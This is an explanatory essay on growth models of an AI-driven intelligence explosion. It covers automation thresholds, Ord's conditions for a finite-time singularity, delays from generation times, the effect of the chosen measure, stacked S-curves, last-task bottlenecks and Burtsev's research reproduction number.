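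Full automation is not always necessary. Suppose machines do a share a of the tasks in producing goods and a share b of the tasks in research, and let σ be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1 per cent. Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity follows if

σ/(1 − a) × b/β > 1

(Their φ is 1 − β here, and their β is b.) This is another form of the shortcut for two inputs, which here are ideas and capital. If machines do half the tasks in both goods production and research, and β is 0.5, any σ above 0.5 is enough.

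Even full automation is not always enough. In the single-loop model, if AI does a share b of the research tasks and people do the rest, the exponent becomes 1 + bλ − β. Runaway growth requires an exponent above 1, so b must exceed β/λ, which is 71 per cent when λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. If λ is 0.4 and β is unchanged, the threshold is 125 per cent, so growth would slow even if AI did all the research.

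These results for partial automation depend on how well plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which the formulas above assume equals 1. Aghion and colleagues think a value below 1 is more natural. In that case, any essential task that still needs people holds back the whole process, and only full automation produces a singularity. They prefer a value below 1 partly because, with a value above 1, their model generally explodes through capital accumulation alone, without any automation.

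Even in the chain-like case, continuing automation can keep growth high. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. If machines take over 10 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, effective research effort eventually grows by 20 per cent a year and the stock of ideas by 40 per cent. These rates then stay constant, and growth accelerates only if automation speeds up. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. So for chain-like tasks, how quickly machines take over the last tasks can matter as much as λ and β.

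Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, apply the threshold to an economy in which AI can do the work of people generally. Capital then includes the AI workers, so investment can increase both. They take output to be proportional to A × K^c, where K is capital and c is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent. Growth is hyperbolic if

λ/β + c > 1

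(Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for β, and β for c.) For the US economy as a whole, they use an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/β, far too low for research alone to cause explosive growth. But growth is explosive if λ/β and c add up to more than 1, so c only has to exceed 0.68. If twice as many machines and AI workers could produce twice as much with the same technology, c would be 1 and the total would be 1.32. They rightly consider this a fairly strong argument, though it assumes that AI can replace people in most kinds of work and that land, energy and other inputs don't run short.

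### Whether human numbers apply to AI

Historical estimates of λ and β describe research by humans. To use this data, Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that AI research effort has the same diminishing returns as human effort. On that assumption, they roughly calculate that current feedback is below the threshold but rising.

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas might get harder to find. One is the burden of knowledge, meaning that scientists have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. An AI system that could absorb far more existing knowledge might largely escape this burden, which would make β smaller for AI than for people. The other reason is that the best ideas may be gone, and in their words a better fisherman "wouldn't change what is in the pond". Duplicated effort might be worse among AI researchers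 than among people, since thousands of copies of one model may all try the same approach first. In the worked example, enough extra duplication to lower λ from 0.7 to 0.4 would turn a singularity within five years into growth that fades.

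## Why growth could be very fast but never infinite

In a power-law model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that this result comes from the choice of formula, and that other equations produce growth that outpaces every exponential but always stays finite. He thinks an intelligence explosion, if one happens, is more likely to be of this kind, because each round of self-improvement must take some minimum time.

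### A more general equation

Ord replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

He requires f(A) to stay positive, so that growth never stops. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A has a singularity at t*. If the integral is infinite, A keeps rising but is finite at every date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard mathematical name for this test, the Osgood condition. Substituting kA^p for f(A) reproduces the earlier formula for t*.

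Super-exponential growth requires less. The percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, only has to rise past every limit as A rises. If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which does rise without limit. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so there is no singularity. The solution is the double exponential

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

A starts at e (about 2.7) and reaches 15 at t = 1, about 1,600 at t = 2, over 500 million at t = 3 and 5 × 10^23 at t = 4.

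Moravec found a borderline case of this kind in 2003, and Ord shows that it belongs to a family. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives triple exponential growth, multiplying by a further logarithm gives quadruple exponential growth, and so on, all without a singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

The band between exponential growth and a singularity is still narrow. In Jones's equation with AI labour, where the exponent is 1 + λ − β, an extra factor of log A matters to the outcome only if λ exactly equals β. Otherwise the power law outweighs it. Ord suggests that the extra factor could arise if each AI researcher contributed in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they benefit a little from each other's work. He also reports that Kurzweil preferred A log A to a higher power because Kurzweil could not see how a finite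 world would yield infinite knowledge. But Ord admits that duplicated effort or a lack of easy ideas could readily push growth out of the band. He would treat the band as a footnote if improvements did feed back instantly.

Capability can also grow very little until just before a singularity. If f(A) = e^A and A starts at zero, then A = −log(1 − t). With t in years, A has reached only about 17 by one second before it becomes infinite. A singularity alone therefore doesn't determine how much capability will grow before the equation stops applying.

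### Rounds that take time

In a differential equation, each gain immediately speeds up the next, but an AI system can't contribute to research until somebody has built it. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too near its speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners may not notice such short steps, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

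Suppose every round takes the same time. Capability after the next round is then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Even if rounds get shorter, only finitely many fit before any given date as long as they never fall below some minimum length. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is finite at every date, however fast f grows.

The table applies this to f(A) = A², starting from A = 1. The second column has no delay. In the third, ten rounds per unit of time each add a tenth of A². In the last, one round per unit of time adds all of A².

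| Time | No delay | Ten rounds per unit of time | One round per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | no value | 16,000 | 2 |
| 1.6 | no value | 26 million | 2 |
| 5 | no value | a number with 110 billion digits | 3.3 million |

With ten rounds per unit of time, A is only 6.1 when the hyperbola reaches infinity, but it passes 26 million soon afterwards. Both delayed cases eventually grow as double exponentials. No physical process could grow that way for long, so an equation can be unrealistic even if it has no singularity.

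### Ord's theorem

AI systems might also shorten the rounds. Let T_n be the generation time of round n, and let the gain be the amount that the round adds to A. Ord proves that A has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite number.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains don't add up to infinity, A stays below some fixed level however many rounds there are. If both conditions hold, let t* be the sum of the generation times. A then passes every finite level before t*, because for any level, some round takes A past it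 for good, and that round finishes before t*.

Two of Ord's examples illustrate that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, about two years and one month in, it has 620 digits. But A never reaches a singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

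In the other example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. These generation times add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains still add up to infinity, so A has a singularity. Yet after 100 years, seven months before the singularity, A has risen by only about 516. For anyone worried about what AI will do in the next few decades, the first example is far more concerning, though it has no singularity. The theorem is correct, but it classifies curves by how they end, and both of these would have stopped matching reality long before then.

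A singularity is possible even if progress comes in discrete rounds. Li and colleagues model progress as a series of separate improvements, with random waits between them that get shorter on average as A rises. If the returns to research, r, are above 1, the waits shrink fast enough that A is certain to reach infinity at a finite date. If r is 1 or below, A never reaches infinity. The randomness affects only the date. For example, with r = 1.386 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, A reaches infinity after 16.65 months in the smooth equation. If each improvement doubles A, the average time to infinity rises to 19 months, with a 90 per cent range from about 10 to 32. A singularity remains possible in this model because the waits can become arbitrarily short.

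### What a minimum generation time would do

Solomonoff's model of Moore's Law with AI researchers meets both of Ord's conditions if each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next doubling. But chip factories take time to build, and experiments take time to run. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

How much a minimum round length changes a forecast depends on how long that minimum is. Suppose that each round of self-improvement doubles capability and halves the length of the next round, and that the first takes a year. Without a minimum, capability becomes infinite after 104 weeks. If no round can take less than a week, capability has risen 64-fold by week 102 and then doubles every week, which would multiply it by several thousand trillion in a year. If no round can take less than 13 weeks, capability has risen eightfold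 by week 91 and then grows 16-fold a year. Growth ends up exponential in both cases, but institutions might conceivably keep up with it if the minimum is 13 weeks.

These figures assume that each round only doubles capability after the rounds have stopped getting shorter. If more capable systems also achieved more in each round, growth could remain super-exponential. Ord regards this combination of increasing gains and a minimum generation time as the default for super-exponential growth. Gains of a fixed percentage per round would produce exponential growth, and gains of a fixed amount would produce linear growth.

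Generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes, is different from doubling time, which also depends on the size of the gain. A round that quadruples capability in two weeks has the same doubling time as one that doubles it in a week. If every round takes two weeks but the gains keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without a singularity. A chart that shows faster and faster doubling is therefore not enough to show that growth is approaching infinity.

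### Whether short loops could carry the whole

Some rounds of improvement are already short. In Ord's examples, improving a model's scaffolding (the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks) takes seconds, designing a better pretraining run takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also gives software the shortest delays and chip production the longest. If the short rounds alone could drive progress, the months needed for a training run would matter much less.

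Li and colleagues add a delay to Jones's equation. In their version, improvements make new ideas harder to find at once, but they add to the AI workforce only after a deployment time D:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

Over any period of length D, the size of the workforce depends only on levels of A from before the period began, so it can't become infinite during the period. The other factor, A^(1−β), can't produce a singularity either, because its exponent is below 1. A is therefore finite at the end of the period, and the same argument applies to each later period, so any fixed delay removes the singularity, however large r is. Growth is still extremely fast if r is above 1. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a rise from a thousand to a million would take about as long as the next rise, from a million to a trillion.

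This proof doesn't cover a second channel through which improvements feed back immediately. A simple extension shows what such a channel would have to do. Let

dA/dt = c A(t)^q × A(t − D)^s

where q is the strength of the immediate feedback and s that of the delayed feedback. If q is at most 1, the argument above still works, because A can grow no faster than exponentially within each period of length D. If q is above 1, A reaches infinity even if the delayed part contributes nothing. The fast loops must therefore pass the threshold by themselves. Slow loops can make progress faster, but they can't make up a shortfall in q.

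Take λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 again, and suppose a share w of the workforce's growth comes immediately from better scaffolding and post-training (further training after pretraining), while the rest must wait for the next pretraining run. In the equation, the workforce is then proportional to A(t)^w × A(t − D)^(1−w). The immediate exponent is 1 + wλ − β, the same formula as for partly automated research, so w must again exceed about 71 per cent.

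Ord doubts that short loops could be so productive. They cover only a small part of what makes AI systems better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly while everything else stays the same. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding may find some gains, but the model itself doesn't change. This argument is persuasive for scaffolding but less so for post-training, which does change the model, and Ord himself attributes much recent progress to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. His doubts rest on judgement, and he doesn't measure how far short loops could go before they needed a new base model.

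The delay would also remain if training runs overlapped. A company could start a new three-month run every week and release a better model every week, but a discovery made today would still take three months to reach a finished model, so the delayed equation would still apply. Shortening the runs would be a better way around the delay. Ord reports that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explored AI systems that speed up their own training and found that this could produce a singularity if it continued indefinitely, though neither suggests it would.

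Delays do not always prevent a singularity. *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) studies equations in which the present rate of change depends on a range of past values, and some of their solutions still reach infinity at a finite date. Anyone who claims that delay rules out a singularity therefore has to specify which feedback is delayed, and by how long. In practice even the fastest AI loop takes some time, so by Ord's argument capability cannot literally become infinite. But if a loop that took minutes were strong enough on its own, capability could follow a hyperbola through many doublings before the delay had a visible effect.

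### How the choice of measure matters

Intelligence has no known natural unit, so the shape of the curve partly depends on how researchers assign numbers to AI systems. If a score A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly, even though both describe the same systems on the same dates.

Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. A player's Elo score is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A chess program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Ord points out that papers sometimes contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with exponential progress elsewhere, though the difference may lie only in the scale.

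Whether growth is super-exponential can therefore depend on the measure. The double exponential from f(A) = A log A becomes an ordinary exponential if researchers measure log A instead. But taking the logarithm doesn't remove a singularity, because if A goes to infinity at t*, so does log A. Ord calls measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Researchers can look for a singularity using any of several similar measures, without deciding which is the most natural.

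The choice matters again when one measure has a ceiling and another doesn't, as with Ord's example of the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system starts out making one mistake per hour of work on average, and its error rate falls steadily to zero over a year. If mistakes occur at random, its record is:

| Years | Mistakes per hour | Mean hours between failures | Chance of an hour's work without a mistake |
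|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The hours between failures follow A = 1/(1 − t), which is exactly the hyperbola with p = 2. Someone who fitted the growth equation to that column would find a growth exponent well above 1 and correctly predict that the hours become infinite at the end of the year. But the error rate fell at a constant pace, which requires no feedback.

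Ord compares the infinity in the table to a singularity in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. That singularity lay at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates, whereas the singularity at the black hole's centre remains in any coordinates. The infinity in the table likewise comes from the measure used.

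Ord thinks the same caution applies to the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, however long they were. The system might still be uncreative, struggle to learn from a few examples or be unable to keep learning on the job. Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon would make generation times collapse, because the horizon measures how long a task a system can complete, while the self-improvement loop depends on how quickly the system works.

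Algorithmic efficiency, the quantity that grows to infinity in finite time in the economists' models, has a similar limitation. Even if it did grow that way, AI systems could remain below human level at work whose results are hard to check.

### What early measurements can establish

The condition for a singularity covers every level of A up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude one. Ord warns companies and regulators of this problem if they hope to detect an explosion from its early growth. For example, suppose a process follows dA/dt = A² until A reaches 1,000 and dA/dt = 1,000A after that. Early measurements would show a growth exponent of 2, but the process has no singularity. Another process starts at A = 1 and follows dA/dt = A up to 1,000, then dA/dt = A²/1,000. It looks exponential for 6.9 units of time and reaches infinity one unit later.

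A rising growth rate isn't enough to make growth infinite in finite time either. Suppose some measure, A, grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after that. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, even though the power-law models would suggest a hyperbola from the first three months.

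Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also consider how the exponent has been changing, and how far and how fast developers can cut the generation time. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times for both pretraining and post-training. This would be useful because a measured floor on generation time would reveal more about the later shape of the curve than another estimate of an exponent close to 1.

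Even the easier task of telling acceleration from steady exponential growth can take most of the available time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement, knows the starting pace and knows exactly how fast the pace would rise if progress were accelerating. In their illustration, if each improvement adds 1 per cent to capability, the observer needs 130 improvements to keep the chance of error to 5 per cent. These take 6.6 months on average, leaving about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but these take about 17 months, leaving less than two months. A real observer would know far less, so progress in a few large jumps might give almost no statistical warning.

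Ord also warns that growth could be dangerous without being explosive, or even super-exponential. If AI made research ten times as fast and then had no further effect on its pace, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Algorithmic efficiency that had been tripling every year would rise about 59,000-fold in a year. Safety work, company decisions and government responses might not speed up to match. A safety evaluation that took three months would span two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

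## How growth could stall and then surge

Most of the models so far follow a single growth law, so progress speeds up, holds steady or fades throughout. A process with several parts can do all three in turn. Growth may slow or nearly stop for a while, forming a plateau, and then surge when researchers find a new method or AI takes over a task that had been slowing the rest. The path depends on what ends each plateau and whether anything is left to cause another.

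### One method after another

Gains from a single method, such as making language models larger or training them to reason step by step, tend to follow an S-curve and eventually level off. Whether overall progress stalls depends on when the next method arrives.

Suppose each new method eventually makes AI systems ten times as capable. On a logarithmic scale, its contribution follows an S-curve, and the middle 80 per cent of the gain takes about 2.2 years. If a new method arrives every year, the curves overlap so much that capability grows at a nearly constant tenfold a year. If one arrives every five years, growth peaks at a pace that would triple capability in a year, then drops to about 6 per cent a year halfway between two methods.

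If AI only helped people exploit existing methods ten times as fast, each surge would take under three months, but capability would still rise only tenfold every five years because the field would wait longer for the next method. Average growth rises only if AI also makes the next method arrive sooner. If each wait were half as long as the last, infinitely many methods would fit into ten years, which meets Ord's Zeno condition, provided the supply of methods never ran out.

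*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) works out what happens when the supply does run out. It models capability as several S-curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points. Each curve starts out as an exponential, so with five equal curves, capability's growth rate is at first five times that of any one curve. The growth rate falls by a fifth of its starting value each time a curve levels off, and capability plateaus after the last inflection point instead of taking off. This result assumes that no further curves appear, and the paper concludes that sustained exponential growth would need new breakthroughs.

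Success with one method may also delay the next. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It treated each noun that kept appearing in abstracts as an idea, and counted how many ideas were active each year. The number rose towards a higher ceiling after two breakthroughs, the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Each time it then fell below the ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since large language models spread in 2022, the number has begun to bend downwards before reaching a new ceiling, though Lu and colleagues consider those years too few for a firm claim.

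Their explanation is that a breakthrough draws researchers away from the neglected ideas that the next one would have to combine. Of about 919,000 moves between subfields in their data, 54 per cent ended in AI. The mechanism is plausible, but a count of nouns measures the variety of what researchers write about, not how capable their systems are. It is also unclear how the mechanism would apply to AIs doing research. Thousands of copies of one model might narrow the search further, or developers might assign some of them to methods that people had abandoned.

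### The last task

A plateau can also come from a task that AI can't do. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work of AI research and does it s times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their old pace. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) for the human part and f/s for the automated part, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces this kind of limit to Amdahl's law of 1967, a rule about how much faster a computation runs when only part of it can run in parallel. The table gives the speed-up for machines 10 times and 1,000 times as fast as people.

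| Share of the work automated | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

With the faster machines, automating the first half of the work doubles the pace of research, while automating the last hundredth multiplies the pace by eleven. With the slower machines, automating the last hundredth raises the pace by only 9 per cent. A large final surge therefore requires machines that are already far faster than people at the rest of the work.

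The "final inflection", loosely a last sudden acceleration, can be defined more precisely as the point at which the last human task is automated. If machines do a share f of the work and people do the rest, research can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f), however fast the machines become. At 99 per cent automation, doubling machine speed from 1,000 to 2,000 times human speed raises the pace of research only from 91 to 95 times the original. At 100 per cent, it doubles the pace. Automating the last task therefore speeds up research and also strengthens the feedback, because further gains in machine speed then raise the pace of research in full proportion.

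Suppose that machine speed rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and take λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 again in Jones's equation. At 99 per cent automation and a machine speed of 1,000, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds only 0.09 per cent to research effort. The growth exponent is then 1 + 0.09 × 0.7 − 0.5, or about 0.56, so the growth rate falls. At 100 per cent automation, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is hyperbolic. The exponent passes 1 only when people do less than 0.04 per cent of the work, and that threshold falls as machines get faster. On these assumptions, research could progress slowly compared with an explosion until almost all of it was automated.

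### Whether the work can be rearranged

The formula already assumes that people spend the time they save on the tasks that remain. At 99 per cent automation, they spend about nine-tenths of their time on tasks that used to be a hundredth of the job. If those tasks need a skill that most of them lack, the speed-up is smaller than the formula predicts.

However, the formula also assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's 1988 reply, which is to take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Suppose researchers still spend 1 per cent of each day on judgement and leave the machines running for the other 99 per cent. The machines then do 1,000 times as much as people would have done in that time. But 1,000 times as many experiments per decision won't produce 1,000 times as much progress if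 decisions were the scarce input.

The real gain depends on how well plentiful machine labour can substitute for scarce human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, using a baseline of 0.61. If machines supply a thousand times as much labour as people do, the paper's formula gives a speed-up of about 6 at 50 per cent automation, 207 at 90 per cent, 959 at 99 per cent and 1,001 at 100 per cent. Most of the acceleration comes before full automation, so there is almost no final surge.

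The human tasks become a constraint again if machine labour keeps growing. At 99 per cent automation, a further thousandfold increase in machine labour raises research effort only 96-fold. In Tadepalli's model the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, yet capability can still become infinite at a finite date if the share shrinks quickly enough. Let a 1 per cent rise in the level of AI technology increase the efficiency of machine labour by η per cent and shrink the human-only share by μ per cent. With σ as the elasticity of substitution, an explosion requires both

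λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

When η is 1, the condition on efficiency is the familiar λ > β. With λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.61, the other condition requires the human-only share to fall by about 18 per cent each time the level of technology doubles. If machine work could not make up for human work at all, the share would have to fall by 39 per cent. Both kinds of progress are needed, because people hold back the whole process if the human-only share does not shrink, and automation only spreads the same machine labour over more tasks if efficiency does not rise.

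To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli assumes that AI masters tasks in order of length. From METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he says this figure is not a probability. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of them. The assumption about length is doubtful for the last few tasks, which may resist automation because their results are hard to check. His model also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so it doesn't show whether experiments or training runs would slow them down.

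Processes that simply take time are the hardest to work around. Extra workers can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month, though they may find a way to do without it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds indirect evidence that sufficiently fast automation can overcome tasks that are hard to automate, but no direct evidence on how far these time-bound processes would limit progress.

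### Growth spurts

The same arithmetic applies to the AI systems themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that this will produce growth spurts. In their example, a model needs two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

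If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, then A is 1 and each process accounts for half the cost. If AI improves only the second process, a tenfold gain in A₂ raises A to 1.82 and a hundredfold gain raises it to 1.98. No gain in A₂ can raise A above 2. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ equals the second process's share of the remaining cost, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.09 after the tenfold gain. This weakens the feedback loop even if AI keeps improving the second process at the same rate.

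If AI later improves the first process a hundredfold too, A jumps from 1.98 to 100. Both processes improved by the same factor, but the first spurt nearly doubled overall efficiency, while the second multiplied it by about fifty. Someone who measured only the first spurt would have had good reason to think that AI contributed little.

A spurt can also end because the process being improved is near its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of what the chip can do, they can improve only by a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. The first spurts should come where checking results takes few resources, as in making trained models run faster, and later ones where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.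 Early spurts would then be a poor guide to how much AI could improve the rest of the work.

### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines feedback, delay and exhaustion in one model. At its centre is a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each infected person goes on to infect:

R = χa/h

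Here a is the recursive gain, the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in AI's research capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, h (σ in Burtsev's notation), is the percentage by which the same improvement makes further progress harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and h is 1, then R is 1.5. If these values are constant and there is no delay, R equals λ/β, the returns to research, but Burtsev lets R change as capability rises.

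If R is above 1, the effect of one small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if R is below 1, the effect fades. Overall progress can be fast in either case. More researchers or computing power speed up every cycle, but in the simplest version of the model they don't change R, because they use up ideas as quickly as they strengthen the feedback.

R can pass 1 well before anyone notices an acceleration because the effect of an extra improvement grows at a rate that rises smoothly from zero. Near the threshold, that rate is approximately

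vh(R − 1) / (1 + vhRτ)

where v is the current speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. Burtsev's reference scenario starts with v = 1/24 a year, h = 2 and τ = half a year. If R were 1.1, the effect would grow by 0.8 per cent a year and take about 87 years to double. No benchmark could detect that.

Faster research makes the growth visible, but the delay limits the growth rate. Each trip round the loop multiplies the effect by at most R and takes at least the delay τ, so the growth rate can't exceed (ln R)/τ, or about 19 per cent a year in the example. Making research a hundred times as fast brings the rate to 15 per cent, and speeding it up further adds little. Only a higher R or a shorter delay raises the cap.

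The episode ends as the available ideas run out. Burtsev supposes that each research paradigm has a frontier, X, and sets the hardening rate, h, to β/(X − x), where x is the level of capability. As x approaches X, h rises without limit and R falls towards zero. A breakthrough that moves the frontier can restart the process. With β = 2, a = 6 and χ close to 1, a system at x = 0.7 has an R of 0.9 if the frontier is at 1. If a discovery moves the frontier to 2, R immediately jumps to 3.9. A series of such discoveries would produce separate surges with slower stretches between them, like the stacked S-curves but with AI feedback driving each surge.

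Burtsev simulates several values of a with the frontier fixed at 1. He places AGI at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human level) at 0.8. The table adds the capability range where R exceeds 1 for each value of a.

| Recursive gain, a | Range with R above 1 | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | none | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
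| 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback saves 22 years on the way to superintelligence even when R never reaches 1. With a = 3, R is above 1 for less than a fifth of the range. That episode ends well before AGI but leaves the system permanently ahead. These times are only illustrations. Burtsev took the 24-year baseline from expert surveys and chose the other values to produce different kinds of path, and he notes that nobody has measured a, χ or h directly.

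He also adds a limit on hardware. In this illustration, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as AGI, and capacity grows at a continuously compounded 25 per cent a year. With a = 3, there is no further wait if capacity when AGI arrives is eight times what AGI needs, but the transition takes longer if it is only twice as much. If the same limits applied to the fastest case in the table, the software would be ready in less than six months, but eightfold capacity would take about ten years to grow to the required level. A surge in software could therefore be followed by a plateau in what anyone could run.

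### From human speed to machine speed

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a path with a single surge. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at their pace. AI then shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises. When generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate set by machines. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a limit. The economist Robin Hanson sees the past growth of the world economy as a similar series of exponential phases.

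Ord's version assumes that each round multiplies capability by a constant factor. For example, each round might double capability, with the first taking a year and each later one taking 10 per cent less time than the last, until rounds take about a month. The acceleration would then last 24 rounds, or a little over nine years, and raise capability about 17-million-fold. The same gain would take 24 years at the original pace and about two at the final pace. A hyperbola would fit the years of acceleration well but would not fit the growth afterwards.

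Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and couldn't predict chaotic systems. Lower ceilings may come from the available resources, silicon chips, neural networks or the training data. The process might even stall because of weaknesses in the AI that began it. Better chips or algorithms could lift some of these ceilings, so a plateau might end in another surge, but no new paradigm could overcome the limits of reasoning itself.

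To model the approach to a ceiling, Ord subtracts a damping term from the growth equation:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

With f(A) = A, this is the ordinary S-curve, where growth starts to slow at half the ceiling. With f(A) = A², growth starts to slow only at 71 per cent of the ceiling and is much faster by then, so there would be less warning before a hyperbolic process ended.

### Whether the curve could reveal the last surge

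A surge is the last one if no remaining bottleneck could later be removed and nobody can raise the limit that stops it. The growth curve doesn't show whether either condition holds.

*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains why it is so hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. Besides the noise in the data, nobody knows the form of the damping. Suppose growth follows dA/dt = A(1 − (A/K)^n). When A is 1 per cent of the ceiling K, damping slows growth by 1 per cent if n = 1, but by only one part in a hundred million if n = 4. If the damping comes from something that hasn't started to act yet, such as a shortage of electricity, even perfect early data contain no trace of it.

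A plateau is just as ambiguous. Suppose AI research settles at about ninety times its original pace. It may have reached the limits of its methods, or AI may be doing 99 per cent of the work, with one task left to automate. The curve is flat either way, but in the second case a further elevenfold jump may be close. A large surge isn't necessarily the decisive one either, since a breakthrough that raises a limit can produce a large jump and leave larger ones to come. The start of the decisive change might not even stand out. In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, the AI's crucial advance is "merely a little bump" in its training logs.

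Measuring the cost of each part of the process would be more informative. Suppose ten equally costly components make up a training pipeline, and AI has made nine of them a hundred times as efficient. Overall efficiency has risen only about ninefold, but an itemised account of costs would show that the tenth component now makes up 92 per cent of the total. If AI then improved that component by the same factor, overall efficiency would jump to a hundred times its starting level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise recommends tracking the frictions in automated AI research quantitatively, since it is unknown when they would start to slow it.

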